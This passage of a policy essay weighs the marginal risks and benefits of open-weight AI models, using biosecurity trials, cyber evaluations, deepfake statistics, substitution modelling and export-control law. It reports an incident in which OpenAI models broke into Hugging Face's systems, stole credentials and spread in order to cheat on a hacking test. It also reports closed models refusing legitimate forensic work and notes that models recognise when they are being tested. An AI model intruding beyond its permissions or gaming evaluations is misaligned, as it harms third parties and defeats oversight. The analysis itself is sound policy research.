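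An opportunistic attacker scores low on most of them. Zhang cites research on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. In an American dataset, about one in five terrorist cases took ten days or less to plan. A capable model would mainly give someone with little money, patience or training the knowledge they lack, which could raise both m and p.

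His lack of resources also limits what he can do with the largest open models, which need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues therefore think that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from these models. But they add that ordinary users can benefit when skilled ones share their own versions of a model.

A sophisticated attacker gains labour from a model more than knowledge. One of Zhang's examples is a group of five criminals who want money quickly and have rented equipment and a budget of at least 50,000 dollars, but know little about any particular victim. A model could research victims and speed up the rest of the work. Such a group would attack somebody anyway, so m hardly changes, but the number of victims or the success rate may rise. The group could also often find a substitute for an open model, which would reduce the effect of a ban.

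Zhang's other example is harder to classify. A radicalised microbiology graduate acts alone, with access to a university laboratory, less than 1,000 dollars and the patience to work for months. He already knows the science, so a model that answers textbook questions adds little. Help with planning and practical problems might add much more, and a test on beginners would not detect that effect.

Developers rarely say which of these people they have in mind. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that some described no attacker, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" without explaining them. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no description of attackers, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

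### A laboratory trial with beginners

The best evidence on beginners in biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved a harmless virus.

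The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials to request.

Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Nine successes are too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

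The other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. More people in the AI group than in the internet group also reached each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

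Multiplying 1.42 by itself for every step of a longer project would be a mistake, because people who manage one step are more likely than others to manage the next. The same analysis put the effect on the whole core sequence at only 1.32.

The effect was small partly because the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, and beginners could not recognise the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

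The trial used closed models, but without the classifiers that normally screen what users ask, so it is a reasonable guide to an open model of similar ability, though a poor one to the best models of late 2026. It also does not cover the microbiology graduate in Zhang's example or a team that could divide the work.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes the wider evidence as mixed. An OpenAI test with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit over the internet alone. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet.

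The type of task probably explains the contrast between that result and the laboratory trial. A model can answer a written question almost by itself, but it can't keep a dish of cells free of contamination. Newer models don't explain the contrast because, according to Zhang, participants in the computer-based study used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which also date from the first half of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown whether better answers have started to make up for poor laboratory skills.

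### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI examined what an expert adversary with plenty of money, rather than a beginner, could do with the models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its staff made private versions of the larger model meant to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and in hacking. An internal committee concluded that even these versions did not reach "High", the level at which the company's own rules require stronger safeguards.

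OpenAI also gave the biology tests to other developers' open models. On most tests, at least one of them scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. Its researchers accepted that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of dangerous capability but thought it would not advance the frontier much.

This was a better test than checking whether the published model refuses bad requests, because it measured what others could do with the weights. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it relied partly on a comparison with existing open models, which can hide a gradual rise in risk. The result also applies only to one model from 2025. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This suggests that companies are finding it harder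 to show that their best models fall below a danger threshold, though it does not establish that Opus 4.6 could provide such help. A developer who publishes a model with similar ability in biology to Opus 4.6 could not simply cite OpenAI's result.

### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

Tests of hacking ability are more recent, and more direct because a model can carry out much of a computer attack itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best open models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

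The lower figure comes from the short tasks, where Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a closed model from November 2025.

Estimates of the lag in general ability, rather than hacking, have also fallen. The research group Epoch AI puts it at about four months, down from six months to a year in an earlier estimate of its own that Zhang cites.

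Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability if the best closed models have just improved quickly. Kimi K3 is an example. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

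| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks | 24% | 32% | 76% |

The American models' ExploitBench score comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On that test, those models gained full control of the target program for an average of 20 of 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

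Kimi K3 was weak compared with the best closed models but a clear advance on earlier open ones. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

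The simulated networks had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers had deliberately left a route through them. An attack that succeeded there would not necessarily succeed against a bank. The results are more relevant to small firms, schools and clinics, which an opportunistic attacker would probably choose anyway.

Cost also matters, because attackers can repeat a cheap attempt many times. AISI calculated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the simulated networks, but a criminal who tries thousands of badly protected targets can accept a low success rate on each.

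None of these tests measures harm to real victims. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have found open models that people had adapted specifically for malicious tasks. This is evidence of demand for such tools, but it doesn't show how much damage they have done. If the lag AISI reports holds, defenders have roughly four to seven months of warning between seeing a new hacking ability in a closed model and facing it in an open model, which nobody can switch off.

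### Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery

One kind of misuse already has many victims. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how open image generators became the main tools for making sexual pictures of real people without their consent, including pictures of children.

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion allow a rough comparison between a closed and an open release. OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which could turn a written description into a realistic picture, in April 2022. It kept the model closed, removed explicit material from the training data, and blocked sexual requests and celebrities' names. Some people got round these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the model on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. That August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, whose training data included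 a substantial amount of pornography. Within months, online communities were adapting it to make sexual images of particular people, and hobbyists soon wrote software that needed only a few photographs of the victim.

The two models also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publishing the weights. The abuse was also not new. Kapoor and colleagues mention an earlier service on the messaging app Telegram that had used cruder software to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models made such images more realistic and let people with no technical skill produce them, and few researchers seem to doubt that this added a great deal of harm.

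The numbers are large, though none of them measures exactly this harm. The main American reporting centre for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These include other offences, such as using AI to write advice on approaching children, and they do not separate open from closed models. The Internet Watch Foundation reported that the number of realistic AI-made abuse videos it found rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large mostly because the starting number was tiny, but the number is clearly rising. Thirty-four services that make fake nude pictures of adults had a combined 24 million visitors in one month of 2023.

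Although this harm can devastate a victim, it doesn't kill thousands of people at once, so H in the break-even formula is smaller than for an epidemic. But m is much higher, and p is close to 1 because nearly anyone who tries will succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country of 100 million people has 20,000 victims a year and that each suffers harm equivalent to 50,000 dollars. The total is 1 billion dollars, or 10 dollars per person, which is twice the break-even burden in the earlier example of a 10-trillion-dollar disaster expected once in 125 years.

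A high total does not by itself justify restricting new releases, because e may be low. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that several well-known image generators could already run on a phone or a laptop, and thought it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. If a rule on new releases prevented 5% of the harm, the break-even burden would fall from 10 dollars to 50 cents. A rule covering only the most capable language models would prevent even less, since most of this abuse comes from image and video generators.

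Better video models are still appearing, so decisions about future releases may matter more for video than for still pictures. Kamachee and colleagues searched online in late 2025 and found that a few open model families accounted for most of the explicit AI video material they could count. They could not tell how much of it showed real people.

The risk is also unequal, because the great majority of these images show women and girls. They therefore gain much more from a restriction than men do, and philosophers who judge a policy by each person's prospects cannot treat the risk as equally shared.

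### Which input is least known?

Researchers have measured something relevant to each kind of harm, but the marginal risk has to be inferred from those measurements.

| Harm | What researchers have measured | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Beginners' success at laboratory tasks with models from 2025 | The effect of newer models, the effect on trained people, and how many would try |
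| Computer attack | Open and closed models' success on simulated networks | Success against real defences, and the resulting losses |
| Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery | Reports to authorities, visits to websites, and which models people use | How much abuse would have happened without open models |

The Hong trial leaves a wide range for AI's effect on p, but m is much more uncertain. The record of biological attacks suggests that about one person in 3 billion attempts one each year. If one attempt in 1,000 caused a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected loss would be about $3.30 per person a year. If open models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, they would add $1.40 to that. Across the trial's whole interval, the effect would range from a saving of about 90 cents to an added loss of $5.40.

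If easier access also raised the rate of attempts to one person in 100 million a year, the added loss would be about 140 dollars per person. That rate is 30 times the historical one but still a hundredth of Bostrom's figure for people whom no punishment would deter.

The chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe and the size of that catastrophe are also guesses here. Still, more trials could narrow the estimates of how much AI helps, and epidemiologists can model how a disease would spread. The least known input is m, because no experiment can measure how many people would try to start an epidemic if it became easy.

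Sexual deepfakes provide some indirect evidence. The number of people making them seems to have risen steeply when the tools became easy to use, so m can rise sharply when misuse becomes easier. But people who make these images usually want gratification, money or power over someone they know, and they run little risk. Very few of them would want to start an epidemic, so the increase in deepfakes is weak evidence of how many new attackers an easier biological weapon would attract.

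## Would limits on open weights hinder attackers or mainly everyone else?

A limit on publishing weights protects people only until attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere. Defenders and ordinary users also have to look for substitutes, and some of them may take longer than attackers to find them.

### Commey's model of delay

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey (2026) worked out what follows if sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers, and defenders each find substitutes for a withheld model at their own pace. By defenders he means the many independent organisations and volunteers who protect software and networks. People who cannot get a model might steal its weights, train an imitation on its answers, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a competitor to publish something similar.

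Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate, λ (lambda), at which it finds an adequate substitute. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Let q be how much the model would help the group. Release makes a difference only if the group would otherwise still be waiting, so the capability it adds by time t is

q × e^(−λt)

The table applies Commey's assumed rates to a period of one year.

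| Group | Assumed rate per year | Average wait for a substitute | Share of the full gain that release adds after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Very long | About 1.0 |

If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers still have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within the year, so release gives them only 39% of the model's value. Defenders search more slowly, so release gives them 50%. If the model is equally useful to both groups, withholding it therefore hinders defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full value from release, because they would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves.

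Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. He shows that other assumptions can easily reverse the result. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders. The result also depends on how useful the released model is to each group. In another of his examples, attackers search for substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain slightly more from release (0.68 against 0.61), because the model is five times as useful to them.

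Even if the rates in the table were right, they would not settle whether to publish. Each group's gain has to be weighted by the good or harm the group would do with it, and Commey adds a separate penalty because nobody can recall the weights after release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with full access defenders would prevent 10 units of harm, sophisticated attackers would cause 6 and opportunistic attackers would cause 2. Release then prevents 5.0 units and causes 4.3, so it is slightly better than restriction before the penalty for irreversibility. If opportunistic attackers would cause 4 units, restriction is better, although every group still searches at the same speed. The gap between 0.39 and 0.50 is not enough to justify release, because it leaves out the group that gains most.

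Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. He assumes that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of defenders' work by 13%. With his starting values, giving defenders the model about 1.7 years early narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Keeping the model closed comes third, and release with almost no safeguards comes a distant last. He warns against reading the 1.7 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he set.

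A head start for defenders achieves something only if they finish installing protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders install protection at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate. With Commey's starting values, in which μ is 2.5, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (0.5) and attackers fast (4), it works only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help.

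Commey also ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Release with safeguards did best in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, the closed model in 18% and release without safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. The closed model's share rose to 32% with wider ranges and fell to 8% with narrower ones. It also varied greatly with the amount of opportunistic misuse, from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that range to 38% in the highest.

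Commey treats the groups' searches as independent. This simplification matters particularly for open models, because when a rival developer publishes a comparable model, all three groups can download it on the same day. Opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero only if nobody else publishes. The best open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If a comparable open model follows after six months on average, every group's rate is at least 2 per year, and release adds at most 14% of the full gain after a year, even for opportunistic attackers. Withholding a model would then mostly give everyone about half a year, and the value of that time depends on how well defenders use it.

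### If open models are outlawed, will only outlaws have them?

The reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban on open weights would stop law-abiding companies and researchers at home, while bad actors abroad would still download the files, because published weights spread around the world within minutes. Opponents of gun control make the same argument when they say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Weights can also spread through a leak. In 2023 Meta sent its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

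Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes Peng and disagrees in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He opposes a ban on all open models but wants the government to be able to ban those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that attackers would need to get the weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on computers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He also points out that governments prohibit pirated works and child abuse images although determined offenders still obtain them. He expects that a banned model would still circulate illegally, but that ordinary companies and users would not want to use it.

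MacCarthy is right that the saying could be used against any prohibition, including worthwhile ones, since people who obey the law always comply more reliably than people who don't. The rule should be judged by how many attacks it prevents and how much it burdens everyone else. His comparison with guns is weaker, because someone has to make and smuggle each illegal gun, whereas people anywhere can copy a file as long as one copy survives.

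He also overstates how much attackers depend on large companies, which varies with the size of the model. According to Commey, the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, so its user does not need a cloud company. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. Few people own close to that many, so a hidden copy of Kimi K3 would be of little use to an attacker who could not rent them.

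Limits on open weights would hinder opportunistic attackers more than sophisticated ones. A state or a well-funded gang can steal weights and either buy hardware or rent it abroad. A person acting on impulse may give up if the first site he tries no longer has the model. Limits on cold medicine similarly closed small drug laboratories while large producers carried on.

### Where the law can reach

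Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. American officials have tried several, with very different results.

Government restrictions are most effective on closed models. Khawam recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A letter to the developer could not have shut off copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

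This kind of control has not so far applied to published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted any model whose weights were already public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its secret weights to one foreign customer, but would not have needed one to publish them to the whole world. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain published weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

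The measure that withdrew it restricts computing power instead. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres outside the United States must now identify the end users they serve from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Exporters also need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies from those countries computing power above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is nearly twelve times the 64 accelerators recommended for Kimi K3, if those are similarly powerful. The rule may slow the training of new Chinese models, but someone who only wanted to run an existing one could stay well below the limit.

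In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on these models works through the government's own purchasing. One law ordered the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Such rules may protect government data, but they don't stop private attackers. Sharma also doubts that a true ban on downloading would be lawful.

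Controls on hosting sites and cloud companies, which MacCarthy favours, lie between these extremes. In September, Sharma reported that the Trump administration was considering making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering adding Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

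### What foreign releases change

Foreign releases make a purely American rule much less effective, but its effects depend on whether it forbids publication or use. If the United States forbade its own developers to publish capable models, attackers, students and hospitals could all still download foreign models such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The rule would prevent little harm and barely affect most users, while American developers of open models would lose the most.

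If the United States also forbade people to host or use the foreign models, lawful American users would lose access to them. Opportunistic attackers in the United States might too, but attackers abroad would not, and they could still attack American computers. MacCarthy accepts that American law does not easily reach facilities and customers abroad. He proposes cooperation with China and points out that the two countries' police already work together against online scams and child abuse networks.

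China may impose limits for its own reasons. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports in July that regulators were talking to Chinese companies about restricting the transfer of model weights abroad. By October the government had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was showing it could stop the supply, though it had not yet done so. If both countries stopped publishing their most capable models, Commey's assumption about opportunistic attackers would become much more realistic, and lawful users would have fewer substitutes. Models already published would remain in circulation.

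Limits on closed models may also push people towards foreign open ones. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that lets them switch between models, so they are probably not typical, and price may explain more of the Chinese share than American policy does. Still, the figure shows that users who want substitutes can easily find them.

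In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which advocates for open models, says that within weeks two security firms had achieved comparable results with older open models. That may be true of finding some flaws, but carrying out a whole attack is harder. In the British tests on simulated company networks in July, the best closed models still got much further than any open one. A limited release can therefore fail to contain the ability to find flaws while still delaying the ability to carry out whole attacks.

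### Hugging Face's use of an open model

The best-documented case of open weights helping defenders is an attack on a company that distributes them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend. The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack.

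Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then ran Z.ai's open model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own computers and finished the work in hours rather than the usual days. This also kept stolen credentials and data about the attacker inside the company instead of sending them to an outside provider.

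Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. OpenAI confirmed that its own models had made the intrusion to find information that would help them cheat in a hacking test. It also said that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact. Commey adds that OpenAI later said an unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible. A ban on open weights would therefore not have prevented this attack and would have taken away the tool the defenders chose.

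Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready to run on their own computers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise advises security teams to test closed models on real malicious material before they need them.

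This is one incident, and nobody has repeated the analysis without GLM-5.2 to see how much slower it would have been. Closed providers could also solve part of the problem by restricting known investigators less. Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers a verified way to do this. Even if one did, an investigator would have to send sensitive material to an outside company.

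### What lawful users would lose

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's report, technology companies published a joint letter defending open models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. They claim that open weights lower costs, increase competition, give customers control over their data and help outsiders find weaknesses. They also concede that developers cannot control weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

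The letter is evidence of what these firms want, but it does not measure what the public would lose and gives no figures for any of the benefits. Many signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and start-ups build products on models they did not have to train. Their claims may still be true, and companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. Commey points out that withholding a model protects a developer's revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer.

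How much a user would lose depends on the best remaining alternative, as marginal risk does. Someone who uses an open model as a cheap chatbot could switch to a closed one and would mainly pay more. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that a long run cost a little over half as much with GLM-5.2 as with Claude, and far less with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices, which leave out the staff and equipment that anyone running a model in-house needs.

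The value of privacy and local control is harder to estimate. An organisation that runs its own copy can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its work, and keep using the same version for years. Closed providers can promise confidentiality, which will be enough for many customers. But a provider or its government can withdraw a model, as Anthropic's customers learned in June.

Researchers would lose access that money may not replace, because they usually need a model's weights to study how it works internally or how easily somebody can remove its safeguards. Just Security suggests restricting the riskiest models to vetted researchers, who would still receive all the components. That would help an established laboratory more than an amateur or a student at an obscure university.

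The effect on competition is uncertain, but open models clearly have many users. National Law Review reports that people have downloaded the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, more than a billion times, and that about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face are based on them. Downloads overstate the number of users, because one organisation may download a model many times. Even so, the figures show that a ban would disrupt a great deal of existing work.

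Open weights also offer less independence than supporters often suggest. Sharma argues that a country can keep a downloaded model forever but will still depend on the supplier for the next version, and often for the chips and cloud services around it. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. However, if a supplier cuts off users of an open model, they can still keep using the version they have.

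### Four users under two rules

Some people would bear more of these losses than others, and a limit on only the few most capable open models would affect different people than a ban on all open models.

| User | Ban on all open models | Limit on the few most capable |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Loses free models that run on a personal computer, and the chance to alter one | Little direct loss, but less cheap access to strong models through hosting services |
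| Hospital | Must trust an outside provider with patient records or do without | Probably little, if smaller models can handle its work |
| Security team | Loses private analysis and a fallback when closed models refuse | May lose the model it most needs against a capable attacker |
| Firm outside the United States | Depends on closed suppliers whose governments can cut it off | Keeps most models, but depends on those suppliers for the hardest tasks |

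A total ban on open weights would stop a student from studying the inner workings of a small model on his own laptop, while a limit on models the size of Kimi K3 would deny him only models that he could not run at home anyway.

A hospital might use a model to summarise notes or sort letters, and smaller open models may well be good enough for that. If all open models were banned, the hospital could sign a confidentiality agreement with a closed provider, as many organisations already do. A ban would be harder on a small hospital that cannot afford such a contract or whose country forbids sending medical records abroad.

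Limiting only the most capable open models could be almost as bad for a security team as a total ban. National Law Review reports that American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open model available when it came out in June, so such a limit might have covered it by the time Hugging Face used it a month later. An older open model might have been good enough for the same analysis, but nobody has tested this. A team facing an attacker with an advanced model has a strong claim to a comparable one, much like the woman in Huemer's gun shop example.

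Firms outside the United States mainly worry about suddenly losing access. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit in June that if America could turn its models off from one day to the next, it would hurt both the economies that relied on them and the American companies. The Commerce Department had partly relaxed its order to Anthropic by the end of June, and Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions. A foreign firm with its own copy of an open model could have kept working through those weeks. If America banned the publication of open models, such a firm would have to rely on Chinese ones. If China banned it too, the firm would be left with closed suppliers or much weaker models.

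The scope of a rule can determine whether it passes the break-even test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of people use open models and that a total ban would cost each of them 100 dollars a year, which averages 4 dollars per person across the whole population. A limit on the most capable models might cost only 0.2% of people 200 dollars each, an average of 40 cents. In the earlier rough calculation for biological attacks, open models added about 1.40 dollars a year to each person's expected loss. If each rule prevented half of that loss, its benefit would be 70 cents per person, so the narrow limit would pass and the total ban would fail.

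If easier access raised the rate of attempts to one person in 100 million, the added loss would be about 140 dollars and both rules would pass. The total ban would then be better only if it prevented at least 3.60 dollars more harm per person than the narrow limit. It might not, because the added danger comes mainly from the most capable models, and sophisticated attackers could evade either rule.

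However, if the law fixed a level of ability and developers kept improving small models, the narrow limit would cover more of them each year. A limit that affected only a few very large models in 2026 could eventually cover the model on the student's laptop.

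## Which narrower measures could replace a ban on open weights?

The third step of the proportionality test is to determine whether milder measures could replace a ban without losing too much protection. Developers, governments and suppliers can combine several such measures, so a ban has to be compared with all of them together.

### Testing the most capable models

In late July 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company had never supported a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted compulsory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and the risk that the model acts against people's intentions. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

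Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it gains if open competitors face delays. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* reports that some critics accused the company of favouring restrictions that would hurt Chinese rivals. Amodei replied that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal. Compulsory tests would bind Anthropic too, and the exemption would spare its smallest competitors. But he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies there from training models on American models' answers. Both policies would hold back the developers of the strongest open models.

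Tests of an open model have to cover what it can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published the same month by the American start-up Thinking Machines, describes the company's tests of its own open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It says even these versions were no more useful for weapons or hacking than existing open models, and concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. But the company was judging its own product, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model's documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers. A compulsory system could let an outside body check such claims.

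Testing requirements can vary with the danger a model poses. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open model that surpasses the best closed models, standard tests for one that equals them, and a simplified check for one well below them. They also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

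Testing prevents misuse only if someone acts on a bad result, which is why MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail. Bans are therefore still needed, but testing can limit them to particular models.

If only one country required tests, attackers could also still download models from another. Amodei says that testing would have to be global and that China might agree to it, because a man-made epidemic would threaten China as well. MacCarthy suggests that the United States require any model sold there to follow its safety rules, which would give China a reason to negotiate, although open models can spread without being sold.

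### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer first gives a few vetted users access, then widens it as evidence of safety accumulates. Thinking Machines suggests starting with defenders, who would use the model through the developer's service to find and fix weaknesses. Some defenders could then adapt the model to their work, and vetted researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access next, and the developer would release the weights only if the earlier stages gave no reason to stop. Until then, the developer could still cut off a user's access.

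The company has a commercial interest in one of these stages, because it sells a service called Tinker that lets customers adapt a model without holding its weights. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes customisation as the company's current focus. The company concedes that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

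*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that for the riskiest models, the last stage of release should be a download for approved researchers only. Biomedical databases such as UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way. Researchers without approval could work in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they can use the model but not copy it. This arrangement would preserve much of the scientific value, but it would exclude many amateurs, and a single approved user could leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

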